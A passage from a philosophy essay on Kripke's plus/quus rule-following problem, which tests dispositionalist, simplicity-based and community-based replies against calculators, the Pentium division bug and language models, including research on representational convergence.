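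If Smith still makes the carrying error when rested and checking the work, Warren's conditions imply that Smith does not mean plus. That may be the right result for someone who rejects every correction, but it seems wrong for a pupil who would accept the correction gratefully. Berg (2025) gives a similar example in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, in which someone calls both elms and beeches "elms" while agreeing that the word applies to only one kind of tree. Warren's account implies that this person's word means "elm or beech," although the person would deny it.

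Critics also suspect that defining "normal" conditions requires assuming what Don means. When Don gives the sum in normal conditions, he might mean plus and be right, or mean some version of quus and be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how a description of normal conditions could rule out the infinitely many versions of quus without saying that Don means addition. Warren denies that his description mentions meaning. He defines normal conditions by the circumstances in which people's mental abilities developed, so oxygen is normal and alcohol is not.

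A defender could add that Warren claims only that meaning plus consists in having certain dispositions, so he doesn't have to deduce what Don means from Don's dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* answer that the same difficulty remains, because Warren must still find a description of normal conditions under which the dispositions determine addition and not any of its rivals.

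The charge of circularity goes too far if it means that nobody can describe a sober, rested person without mentioning addition. Guardo's Privilege Argument is a better objection. Suppose that Don is disposed to give the sum when sober and some other number when drunk. He has both dispositions now, so a dispositionalist must explain why the sober one fixes what he means. The dispositionalist can't reply that the sober answers are the right ones, since they are right only if "+" means plus. Guardo considers this an ordinary demand. Neuroscientists who say that the outer layer of the brain stores general knowledge can support the claim with brain scans and studies of patients with brain damage, but he sees no comparable explanation of why one kind of disposition should determine correctness.

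Berg argues that the stability condition also fails to exclude rival functions. Suppose Don tries 68 + 57 over and over and answers 125 every time. "Temporal quaddition" is the function that agrees with quus on prime-numbered attempts and with plus on the rest. If Don meant temporal quaddition, he would be wrong on every prime-numbered attempt. But primes make up only 16.8% of the first thousand numbers and 7.8% of the first million, and their share keeps falling toward zero. Don's answers therefore satisfy Warren's stability condition for temporal quaddition as well as for addition.

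Warren can't insist that addition fits all of Don's answers, because he allows that people sometimes err even in normal conditions, where "some rogue interfering factors may have slipped through the net." If the rule were whichever function fit his answers most closely, it would be one that counts each of Don's actual slips as correct. Berg concludes that Warren has tried to filter out errors when he needed to explain what makes them errors.

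### Will and should

Kripke thought that the normativity problem lay behind the others. If Don means plus, he *should* answer 125, but a disposition is only a fact about what he *will* answer. How damaging this is depends on how strong a requirement "should" expresses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he had only a conditional requirement in mind. Guardo uses a requirement of this kind, on which Don should answer 125 if he cares about giving the true answer. Handfield and Bird think that, questions of justification aside, the error and normativity problems are two aspects of the same problem, because both concern how a person's answer can differ from the correct one.

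Reiland's *Rule-Following II* explains why justification can't always be put aside. People use words intentionally, so a word's meaning should guide them and give them a reason to use it as they do, and a disposition does neither. But Reiland distinguishes this from the question of how a mind represents anything at all. Representing something can't always be an intentional action, because acting intentionally already requires representing what one is doing. It is therefore unfair to demand that every theory of representation account for guidance, and Reiland reports that most dispositionalists now aim only to explain representation.

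A developer asking whether a model computes addition can also set guidance aside, and needs only to distinguish correct outputs from errors.

### A finite table of inputs and outputs

Dispositionalism has an advantage with language models, because it is easier to say exactly what a model would do. A model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the sequence can be no longer than the model's context limit. Suppose that the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the limit is 1,000. The number of possible inputs is then 100,000 + 100,000² + … + 100,000^1000, or slightly more than 10^5000, which is finite, though too many for anyone to write out.

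A model's weights, decoding method (the procedure for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities) and length limits together determine a finite table of inputs and outputs. If the method always takes the most probable token, the table has exactly one output for each input. If the method chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities, the table gives the probability of each possible output for each input.

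The table of the model's inputs and outputs is settled before anyone runs the model. If 68 + 57 fits within the context limit, there is a fact about what the model would output, even if no one has tested it on that problem. Goodman's question about untested inputs therefore has an answer for every input the model can accept, but developers can discover only a tiny fraction of those answers by running it.

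This picture idealizes the hardware. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations can affect the result. If a machine kept only three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 would round to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first would give 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 would round to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale, and the order can vary with the chip or the workload. When two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and all the later text may change too. To get one exact table, we also have to fix the order of operations and the method of rounding, and assume that the chip follows both.

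### Beyond the context limit

Suppose a model's context limit allows problems with numbers of up to 300 digits, and the model gets every one of them right. Its table is part of addition, but also part of each of the infinitely many versions of quus with a cutoff of 10^300 or higher. This doesn't affect the model's users, because they can't enter a longer problem. But if developers extend the context limit, they get a system with a new table, and the old table does not determine the new entries. Boghossian's point about Don's brain applies here, because what a system would do after someone rebuilt it is not automatically a disposition it has now.

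Adding storage outside the model leaves its weights unchanged, just as more paper leaves Don's brain unchanged. Suppose a short program shows the model one column of a sum at a time, together with the carry, and writes the model's answer to a file. The context then has to hold only one column. If the model gets all 200 possible columns right, those answers determine the sum of any two numbers, however long, provided the program keeps running and the file has room to grow. This setup implements Warren's composite disposition and is a good answer to the finitude problem, but it is an answer for the combined system, in which the program supplies the procedure of moving from column to column.

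In other cases too, the answer to what a system is disposed to do can depend on which system one means. Handfield and Bird describe a pile of uranium large enough to melt down, with a safety mechanism that drops boron rods into it if radiation rises. The uranium alone is disposed to melt down, but the system made up of the uranium, rods and mechanism is not. Similarly, if a company offers a model through a service that cuts every answer off after 100 digits, the model could be disposed to add 150-digit numbers even though the service is not.

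Linguists call what a speaker knows competence and what the speaker produces performance, and many discussions of models borrow the distinction. The distinction is safest where something outside the model causes the failure, as with the 100-digit cutoff. If the weights themselves produce wrong answers to long sums, Handfield and Bird's argument suggests that the model has no hidden disposition to add them. Claiming that it still has the competence requires other evidence, such as evidence that it carries out the right steps but slips in one of them.

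### When errors increase with length

Experiments have found that real models become less accurate as sums get longer. To see what Warren's conditions would imply for such a model, suppose it works column by column, samples each token according to its probability, and gets each column wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. An answer is right only if every column is right, so the chance of a right answer with n columns is 0.99^n.

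| Columns | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

The model usually gives the sum of ten-digit numbers, but with 100-digit numbers it gives a wrong answer about 63% of the time. That share stays near 63% over repeated attempts instead of approaching zero. The model's answers to 100-digit sums are neither general nor stable in Warren's sense, so under his conditions they do not show that it means plus.

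If decoding always selects the most probable token, the model gives the same output each time it runs on the same input, apart from the effects of rounding. Running it again therefore repeats a wrong answer, whereas a person who rechecks their work may catch the mistake because the second attempt can go differently.

Warren could move from whole sums to single columns, as his composite dispositions allow. The model with random choices gets 99% of columns right, which is surely an overwhelming majority. Its constant 1% error rate still doesn't approach zero, but we could amend the condition to apply to the majority answer across repeated attempts. With three attempts per column, the chance of a wrong majority answer falls to about 0.03%, and the chance of getting all 100 columns right rises to about 97%. With this amendment, most of the wrong answers to long sums count as mistakes in adding.

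This is probably the best argument for saying that a model can mean, or at least compute, plus while often getting sums wrong. It assumes that the errors are independent and that the model works column by column. If the errors are not independent, three attempts that share a tendency to drop a carry will agree on the wrong digit. If the model produces whole answers in some other way, there are no single-column dispositions to combine, and we cannot tell from the table of inputs and outputs which way it works.

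It is also unclear what normal conditions would be for a model. A tired or drunk person is in an unusual state, but a model that fails on a long sum uses the same weights in the same way as when it succeeds on a short one. If our only reason for saying that length interferes with the model is that it stops giving sums for long inputs, we have assumed that sums are what it should give. Warren's appeal to history avoids this assumption. The closest counterpart for a model is the range of conditions in its training, which might include sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. Errors on 100-digit numbers would then fall outside normal conditions and no longer count against plus. But the dispositions that do count would cover only numbers with up to 20 digits, so they would also fit a version of quus with its cutoff at 10^20. Solving the error problem this way therefore brings back the finitude problem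 for numbers that people can easily type.

### Kripke on machines

Someone who gives up on human dispositions might point to a calculator instead, since its circuits seem to embody addition whatever anyone thinks. Kripke replied that a calculator accepts only finitely many numbers and can break. Feser (2012) summarizes the argument in *Kripke contra computationalism*. If a machine gives 5 as the sum of numbers larger than any it has handled before, we could say either that it is malfunctioning or that it was computing quaddition all along. The right description depends on which program the machine is running, and that is what we were trying to find out from its behavior.

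Kripke's book gives melting wires and slipping gears as examples of what most owners would consider faults in a machine. But a designer might have intended the machine to use them, and then the same output would be correct. In a 1984 lecture, Kripke extended the argument to functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by their roles in a system, much as a program's states are. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) presents his views from a transcript of the lecture. If no physical fact about a machine determines its program, then having a mental state can't simply be a matter of running a certain program.

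Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, defends the usual account of physical computation against this argument. He argues that a minor and natural addition to the account answers Kripke's criticisms without circularity. One could reply this way by saying that a machine computes the function whose values it would give if it had enough time and storage and its parts kept working in the same physical way. A calculator with a melted wire no longer meets this condition, so its strange outputs don't count, and we can describe the melted wire without mentioning addition.

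Kripke's supporters can answer that every real machine matches its program imperfectly, and that we recognize the imperfections only because we already assume which function the machine computes. This objection is weak in the case of the melted wire, since an engineer could find the physical change by comparing the calculator with its earlier state. It is much stronger when nothing has changed. In 1994, users of Intel's Pentium chip learned that it made errors in certain divisions because a table built into the chip was missing five entries. For example, it gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382 for 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727. No part had failed, and chips of the same design gave the same wrong answer every time.

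The Pentium was working perfectly by the physical test, and was computing a function slightly different from division. People called the difference a bug because Intel had designed the chip to divide. A trained model's errors are usually more like the Pentium's than like those of a calculator with a melted wire, because they come from weights that work just as they did at the end of training. We can therefore use physical normality to detect when a chip running the model has failed, but not to identify which of the model's outputs are mistakes when the chip is working.

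### One gate, two functions

Even when a machine never fails and has only four possible input combinations, its behavior can leave open which function it computes. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. Each input and output carries either a low voltage, between 0.2 and 0.7 volts, or a high one, between 1.0 and 1.5 volts. The output is high only when both inputs are high. Engineers usually label one voltage range 1, for true, and the other 0, for false, but they can choose which range gets which label.

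| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high voltage counts as 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If low voltage counts as 1, it computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. The voltages are the same in both cases, so measuring them more carefully gives no reason to prefer either labeling.

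A few functions stay the same when every 0 becomes 1 and every 1 becomes 0. A gate that turns low into high and high into low computes NOT under either labeling. Fresco and colleagues show that such functions become rarer as the number of inputs grows. Of the 65,536 yes/no functions with four inputs, like the refund policies discussed earlier, only 256 stay the same.

The same exchange of labels makes an adding circuit compute a different function. Suppose a circuit adds four-digit binary numbers and drops any fifth digit. With the usual labels, 2 is 0010, and 0010 + 0010 gives 0100, which is 4. If we swap the labels, we enter 2 with the voltages that previously stood for 1101. The circuit adds 1101 and 1101, drops the fifth digit and produces the voltages for 1010, which we now read as 0101, or 5. In general, the circuit now computes x + y + 1, still dropping any fifth digit. Fresco and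 colleagues give a related example with continuous voltages. A box that adds its two input voltages also multiplies if we treat the voltages as logarithms.

They hold that measurement can settle the pattern of voltages and that only the labels are open, so they do not conclude that every object computes every function. They also allow that the labels can sometimes be settled. They discuss a locust neuron that adds under one labeling and multiplies under another, and they suggest that researchers look at neighboring structures to decide between the two.

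A language model also depends on labels. It works with numbers that stand for tokens, and a separate file maps each number to a piece of text. If someone swapped the entries for "4" and "5" in the part of the file used to display output, a model that used to answer 4 to 2 + 2 would answer 5, with the same weights. This is less troubling in practice than quus, because the keyboard, the screen and the file fix the labels for every input at once, so labels learned from small sums still hold for large ones. Quus agrees with plus on small sums under the same labels and differs only when the numbers get big.

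## The reply from simplicity and naturalness: plus is the better candidate

Many people first respond to quus by saying that plus is simpler. That can be a principle for interpreting a system, namely that we should say it computes plus if plus and quus both fit everything it has done. It can also be a claim about learning, that people or neural networks tend to extend their examples in simple ways. Experiments can test the claim about learning, but the principle of interpretation needs an argument. Even if networks strongly tend to learn simple functions, one might still learn quus, and anyone who applied the principle to its first few thousand sums would then describe it wrongly.

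The principle is attractive because it might solve the finitude problem. If simplicity can decide between plus and the versions of quus whose cutoffs are too large for Don to reach, we don't need to imagine him with a bigger brain.

### Lewis on eligible meanings

David Lewis made the best-known case for this reply in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that share them are alike regardless of what words anyone uses. His examples of perfectly natural properties are unit charge and sphericality. Adding is less natural than these, but in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Lewis says that "quadding is worse by a disjunction," since to quadd is to do one thing if both numbers are small *or* another if they are not. Quaddition is therefore a less "eligible" thing to intend than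 addition.

Lewis thought this vindicated the naive answer to the skeptic. A person who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get big, while a person who quadds starts doing something different, and nothing in Don amounts to an intention to treat big numbers differently. But Lewis accepted that the naive answer requires a theory of properties that explains why cases of adding are all alike in a way that cases of quadding are not.

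On the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, Lewis thinks that a word means what the best interpretation of its use assigns to it, which is the most natural candidate consistent with that use. Don's use of "+" rules out multiplication, and his disposition to answer 125 rules out quus with a cutoff at 57. Plus is a better candidate than the versions of quus with cutoffs he could never reach because it is more natural. Lewis also needed naturalness for his account of the laws of nature, so he did not invent it for this purpose.

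### Grue, bleen and a choice of vocabulary

Whether a definition contains a disjunction depends on which words are taken as basic. Goodman showed this with a second predicate, "bleen," which is true of blue things examined before t and of green things not examined before t. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as true of grue things examined before t and of bleen things not examined before t. This definition has the same form as ours for "grue," so we can't reject grue merely because its definition mentions a time.

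We can build the same symmetry for quus. Let "five" be the function that gives 5 for every pair of numbers, and let "flus" give 5 when both numbers are below 57 and their sum otherwise.

| Function | Both numbers below 57 | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| plus | the sum | the sum |
| five | 5 | 5 |
| quus | the sum | 5 |
| flus | 5 | the sum |

Whether plus is simpler than quus depends on the terms we start with. If we start with plus and five, quus needs a disjunctive definition, as plus below the cutoff and five otherwise. But if we start with quus and flus, plus is the one that needs a disjunction, because we have to define it as quus below the cutoff and flus otherwise. Lewis therefore needs a starting vocabulary that is privileged whatever language people speak, and his natural properties are supposed to supply it.

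Goodman found the privilege in human practice instead. People have used "green" in many successful generalizations and hardly ever used "grue," so "green" is better entrenched. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, Goodman favors the one with the better entrenched predicate. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, points out that this history might be an accident. Quine tried to remove that worry by appealing to evolution. He argued that people find green things similar because noticing them helped our ancestors survive. This may explain our confidence about colors, but it is less convincing for sums, because our ancestors had no use for adding large numbers.

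Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, objects that nobody has explained how to measure entrenchment. For example, it is unclear whether each run of a home experiment that can be repeated thousands of times a day should count as much as a CERN experiment that took twenty years to prepare. He adds that entrenchment would favor an old theory with many special corrections over a new theory that is simple and accurate. These are serious problems for a general account of science. In the narrower case of plus and quus, entrenchment clearly favors plus, but only because people have in fact added, and Goodman's rule would favor quus if they had quadded for centuries.

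### Measuring simplicity by program length

Computer scientists have a more exact measure, called description length or Kolmogorov complexity. The description length of a function in a given programming language is the length of the shortest program that computes it. In Python, these two expressions compute plus and quus for whole numbers a and b:

```
a+b
a+b if max(a,b)<57 else 5
```

The first has 3 characters and the second has 25. A programmer could shorten the second a little, but plus would still be much shorter.

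Quus would become shorter to write than plus if Python's "+" computed quus and everything else worked as before. Quus would be `a+b`, with 3 characters, and plus would be `a--b`, with 4, because subtracting the negative of b is the same as adding b.

A standard theorem limits how much such changes can matter. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson 2011) states it for programs that produce a given string, and the same reasoning covers functions. For any two general-purpose languages P and Q, there is a constant c such that, for every function, the shortest program in P and the shortest program in Q differ in length by at most c. To run a Q program in P, one can put an interpreter in front of it, written in P, that carries out Q instructions. The interpreter has a fixed length, so it adds the same amount to every program.

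A constant can still reverse the order of two particular functions. If plus is d characters shorter than quus in P, then in Q plus may be up to c characters longer than it was in P, and quus up to c characters shorter. The theorem therefore guarantees that plus is still shorter in Q only if d is greater than 2c. In ordinary Python, d is about 22, while an interpreter for a full programming language usually takes thousands of characters. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover plus and quus, though it would cover two functions whose lengths differed by a million characters.

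Any function that a program can compute is simpler than all but finitely many others, because in any language only finitely many programs are as short as the function's shortest program. Plus is therefore simpler than all but finitely many versions of quus, of which there are infinitely many, one for each cutoff. But this doesn't favor plus over quus with its cutoff at 57, which is also simpler than all but finitely many of its rivals.

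### Fixed costs and growing costs

Aaronson considers some of this dependence on language harmless. He imagines a programming language that has no multiplication but does have the function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A normal person, he says, would either change languages or define multiplication in terms of F and then forget about F. The definition is short:

xy = (F(x, y) − F(x, 0) + y) / 2

For 3 and 4, F(3, 4) is 62 and F(3, 0) is 42, so the formula gives (62 − 42 + 4) / 2 = 12. The programmer has to write this definition only once, however many multiplications follow. A speaker who has only "grue" and "bleen" can likewise define "green" once and then use it freely.

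Aaronson therefore separates a fixed overhead from the rate at which descriptions grow as problems get larger. A bad vocabulary might make every hypothesis ten times as long, but it would not turn slow growth into exponential growth. Only a difference in what the language can express could do that. For example, someone who knew nothing of differential equations could use Newton's mechanics only through a huge table of precomputed solutions, and might find the theory as clumsy as Ptolemy's system of epicycles. Aaronson calls grue a "small-n effect," where n is the size of the learning problem, and he concedes that the choice of vocabulary could matter for predicting the color of emeralds.

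This distinction works well against a program that memorizes answers. A table of sums for all pairs of numbers with up to n digits has 10^(2n) entries, which is 10,000 for two digits and a trillion for six, while the program `a+b` stays the same length. The same contrast holds in any general-purpose language. But the distinction doesn't help against quus, whose program also has a fixed length and needs only one extra comparison and the number 5.

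### When the symmetry breaks

Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that the symmetry between green and grue is less of a threat than Goodman made it seem, because other facts usually break it. Gems of the same type generally have the same physical properties, including color, but their grue-like properties are not constant in this way. We can infer from this that unexamined emeralds are green.

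Goodman's defender could replace this fact about gems, and every other fact in science, with a grue-like counterpart. Norton replies that the two complete descriptions would then be perfectly symmetrical, and we would have no reason to think they describe different worlds. He compares this with a night in which all lengths and durations double and all masses halve. Gravity aside, every law keeps the same numerical constants. An emerald that used to reflect green light at 550 terahertz would now reflect light at 275, but every clock and spectrometer would have changed to match. Norton concludes that "everything doubled" is another way of describing a world in which nothing happened.

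Unless one redescribes everything, perfect symmetry is possible only in very contrived cases. In Norton's example, some emeralds are shaped like left or right hands, but each emerald exists in its own disconnected space. Since nothing can travel between the spaces, there is no fact about whether two emeralds have the same handedness.

Ordinary arithmetic breaks the symmetry between plus and quus. If x + y equals x + z, then y equals z. Quus lacks this property, since 2 quus 57 and 2 quus 90 are both 5, and no renaming of the numbers would give it the property. So plus and quus are not two notations for one function. But this difference is not by itself a reason to prefer either function. For emeralds, the reason to prefer one hypothesis comes from what we know about gems, and Norton accepts that this knowledge depends on further inductions. For a program, it comes from what we know about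 how people write programs.

Norton's argument therefore helps with Goodman's question about untested cases, but not with Kripke's question of which function "+" stood for.

### Can anyone measure grue?

Scorzato looks to measurement for the asymmetry. He starts from a general form of Goodman's trick, in which one defines a quantity Ξ that is zero exactly when all of a theory's laws hold. Any theory, however complicated, can then be written as one short law, Ξ = 0. He considers this dependence on language "fatal" to ordinary description length as a criterion for choosing theories.

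To block the trick, Scorzato requires a single direct measurement to give one central value with a convex margin of error, meaning that the margin contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A thermometer can give 20 ± 1 degrees, but no single direct reading is "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1." Suppose someone examines a newly found green emerald very close to time t, with a slightly inaccurate clock. The result is one connected region in terms of color and time, but two separate regions in terms of grue and bleen, because the stone is grue if the clock is a little fast and bleen if it is a little slow.

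One objection is that someone might build a device that detects grue directly. Scorzato answers that if the device gives one wide margin covering both possibilities, the grue theory becomes less accurate. If the device is as precise as a color detector, the theory needs new laws and new measurable quantities, which make it longer. He defines a theory's complexity as the length of its assumptions in its shortest formulation, counting only formulations that are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision.

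This is a plausible way to separate green from grue, since people can't choose what they can measure as freely as they choose their vocabulary. Scorzato aims only to describe how scientists choose among theories, and does not try to prove that simpler theories are more likely to be true.

The approach seems much less promising for quus. Measurements of color and time have margins of error, but a program can tell exactly whether a whole number is below 57. If we take quus and flus as our basic functions instead of plus and five, no measurement becomes less precise. Plus and quus then appear to have equally short formulations, and Scorzato's requirement gives no reason to reject either.

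### Objections to Lewis

Kripke considered the appeal to simplicity and rejected it. Simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses when each states a possible fact. His skeptic denies that either "Don means plus" or "Don means quus" states a fact, and calling one of them simpler does not give it a fact to state.

This is a good objection to anyone who offers simplicity as evidence of what Don means, but for Lewis the naturalness of plus is part of what *makes* it true that Don means plus, just as Don's use of "+" is. That is the kind of answer Kripke asked for. We can still ask why naturalness should have this role, as Guardo asked why sober dispositions should count but not drunken ones. Lewis would reply that favoring natural candidates is part of what interpretation is, and that without some such ranking no word would have a definite meaning. That will not persuade someone who already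 accepts the skeptic's conclusion.

Crispin Wright objects that Don can tell that 125 accords with what he means by "+" without reviewing his past sums and looking for the best explanation of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia says critics are likely to make a similar objection to Lewis, since people do not work out what they mean from facts about naturalness either. It also raises the question of why Don's own opinion about what he means should carry special authority if objective naturalness settles it.

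Lewis can answer that a speaker need not consult the facts that fix what he means. The facts that fix what Don means by "+" also fix what he means by "plus," so when he says "by '+' I mean plus," his statement is true without his having to infer anything. That explains why he is rarely wrong, though perhaps not why he feels entitled to his answer. The issue hardly arises for a model, because nobody needs the model to know what it computes.

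Paul Boghossian's objection is harder to meet. He sees "no obvious notion of naturalness" that covers both natural properties, which explain similarities and laws, and natural functions in mathematics. Lewis could start from the idea of the next number, define plus with two equations, and point out that quus needs an extra condition. But he would have to explain why "next number" belongs in the basic vocabulary. Physics might give us a reason to include charge, but it doesn't obviously give us a reason to include anything about numbers. If the only reason is that mathematicians find the next number a convenient starting point, Lewis has returned to something like Goodman's entrenchment.

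In practice, people also often want functions with a break in them. Consider a shop that charges $5 for shipping on orders below $50 and nothing on the rest. If all its tests use orders below $50, the function that always returns 5 passes, and it is more natural than the one the shop wants. Lewis can say that the shop's written policy is part of the relevant use and rules out the simpler function. But then naturalness can't settle the matter until we decide whether the relevant use includes only a program's outputs or also the instructions its authors had.

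### Trading simplicity against mistakes

If an interpretation has to fit everything a system does, a single wrong sum rules out plus, however natural plus is. A looser requirement would allow a more natural function to fit less well. One way to make this exact is to add the length of a function's description to the length of a list of its exceptions, and choose the function with the smallest total.

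Smith always forgets to carry. Of the 100 pairs of last digits, 45 have a sum of 10 or more, so if Smith answers every problem with two numbers from 0 to 99, about 4,500 of the 10,000 answers will be exceptions to plus. "Addition without carrying" is the better candidate because it needs no exceptions and its description is only slightly longer. If Don gets three of the same problems wrong through carelessness, plus with three exceptions will probably be the better candidate.

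For the faulty Pentium chip, the result depends on how long the record is. Division with one exception is a good description of a short record with one wrong quotient. A complete record of the chip's outputs would contain an enormous number of wrong quotients, and describing the five gaps in the chip's table would take far less text than listing those quotients. On the complete record, the method would therefore classify the chip as correctly computing its own faulty function. Calling the wrong quotients errors would then require giving simplicity extra weight as the record grows, and description length offers no reason to do that.

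### Features that look unnatural to us

So far the candidates have been functions that people can describe. Buckner raises the possibility that neural networks rely on features of their inputs that would strike us as no more natural than grue. His evidence is adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a network fail. In one case, researchers changed a picture of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, and an image classifier labeled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

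Buckner describes a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that challenged many researchers' initial assumption that such failures came from accidental patterns in the training images. They found that networks trained only on adversarial images could still classify new, natural images well. Training networks on images without the features that people can't recognize made them harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. The networks seem to have found patterns that do help predict the labels, although people can't see them.

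Buckner suggests that some of these patterns may be artifacts, which carry useful information but come partly from the way a system processes its input, not just from the objects in the pictures. For example, a lens flare in a photograph shows where the light was, but nothing in the scene has the flare's shape. Other patterns may be real but invisible to us, like the differences in plumage that birds with an extra type of color receptor can see.

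If Buckner is right, entrenchment and Quine's innate sense of similarity are poor guides to what a network is doing, because both reflect human history. The objection has less force against Lewis, since natural properties in his sense don't depend on what people notice. But he would still need a way to identify them, and our impression that a property looks gerrymandered would not be enough.

### Whether separate networks converge

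Buckner suggests trying many different learning methods on the same data to tell real features from artifacts. A feature that keeps appearing is less likely to be an artifact of one method. Researchers have since studied the related question of whether separately trained networks come to represent their inputs in similar ways, and have done so on a large scale. A representation here is the list of numbers that a network produces internally when it processes an input.

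In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. If that were right, Lewis's supporters could argue that the world itself favors some ways of classifying things. But *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers do not agree on what the representations are converging to.

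The evidence for convergence has also become weaker. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. Representations with more dimensions, relative to the number of inputs compared, get higher scores by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances at a high score. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which inputs were paired with which and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

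After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still agreed about neighbors, meaning which inputs a network represents as closest to a given input. Among 1,001 inputs, two networks would share about 1% of their 10 nearest neighbors by chance, and the real networks shared significantly more. The networks did not agree on how far away the neighbors were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise distinguishes relations among inputs from distances, and reports the same pattern when measuring distance along a curved surface instead of in a straight line.

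Some of the similarity may come from the networks' design rather than from what they learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Untrained models scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity and trained ones scored 0.612, so training had made the models less alike. Gröger and colleagues found that size inflates this family of scores, so the exact figures deserve some caution. *Convergence Without Understanding* also found that models that represented their inputs similarly still reasoned about them differently.

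*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes two other possible explanations of convergence. Training may favor simple representations, or fewer representations may work for many tasks at once than for a single task. In either case, networks could converge without having found what Lewis would call natural properties. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the networks share a design and much of their training data, since Buckner's test depends on using different methods.

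Even strong agreement about neighbors would not show whether a network computes plus or quus. Two networks could both represent 57 as close to 56 and 58, yet one could output 125 for 68 + 57 and the other 5.

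## Replies that place the standard outside the model: community, specification and training history

The Pentium's wrong quotients were errors because Intel designed the chip to divide, but nothing in the chip recorded that aim. The standard that separates correct answers from mistakes may therefore lie outside the speaker or machine, in a community, a written specification, or the history that produced the system. Kripke's answer to the skeptic relies on the community.

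### What a community may say about Jones

Kripke calls an answer to the skeptic "straight" if it finds a fact that the skeptic missed. He instead offers a "skeptical solution", which accepts that no fact about a speaker, Jones, makes Jones mean plus. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this implies that nobody means anything only if we also assume that the sentence "Jones means plus" gets its meaning from a possible fact that would make it true. Kripke drops that assumption and asks when people may properly assert the sentence and how it is useful to them.

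On his account, people may say that Jones means addition by "+" if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on simple sums, and his mistakes are of a familiar kind. If Jones answers 115 to 68 + 57, he has probably forgotten to carry, and others can see that he used their procedure but made a mistake. If he answers 5, and often gives answers like it, they lose their grounds for saying that he means addition. Smith, who always forgets to carry, fares better on this account than he did under dispositionalism, because his neighbors can say that he means addition but adds badly, as long as he gets enough sums right.

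People make such statements because they need to know whom they can rely on. Kripke imagines a customer who gives a grocer a slip marked "five red apples." The grocer counts to five and hands over an apple at each number. Saying that this grocer means five by "five" distinguishes him from a grocer with quus-like habits, who might count normally up to some number and then do something else.

Jones can also say "I mean plus" about himself with no evidence beyond his own confidence, but other people may overrule him. Nobody can overrule a Robinson Crusoe who has lived alone since birth, so whatever seems right to him is right. Kripke concludes that the idea of a rule guiding a person has no real content if we consider that person in isolation. But he allows outsiders to say that Crusoe follows rules if they apply their own community's criteria to him. By the same reasoning, people could say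 that a model adds if its answers meet their usual criteria for addition, even if they know nothing about its weights.

Kripke treats it as a brute fact that people mostly agree about sums. He does not define the correct answer as the one most people would give, and he does not offer their agreement as the fact that makes "+" mean plus.

### Communities are finite too

Simon Blackburn objects that a community is in no better position than Crusoe. Its members are disposed to do only finitely many sums, so those sums fit a version of quus with a cutoff beyond them. The objection that whatever seems right to Crusoe is right would apply equally to the community. Blackburn adds that Crusoe could check his present use of a symbol against his past use of it. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, and also Colin McGinn, agree that a practice requires many occasions but not many people.

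This objection is strong against theories that replace one person's dispositions with everyone's. Paul Horwich, for example, says that a person's word means whatever it means in that person's community, and he explains the community's meaning by how its members are disposed to use the word. Horwich can say that Smith is wrong because most people carry. But if everyone forgot to carry, his theory would seem to imply that 28 was the right answer to 19 + 19. His theory also still has the finitude problem. The objection is weaker against Kripke, because he never claimed that agreement singles out plus.

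A more serious objection for Kripke is that the skeptical solution relies on the facts about rules that it denies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops this objection for two versions of the solution. In one version, every statement like "Jones means plus" is false, but people should keep making such statements when Jones agrees with them, because doing so is useful. But "say this only when Jones agrees with you" is itself a rule, and if there are no facts about what accords with a rule, there is no fact about whether anyone has followed this one.

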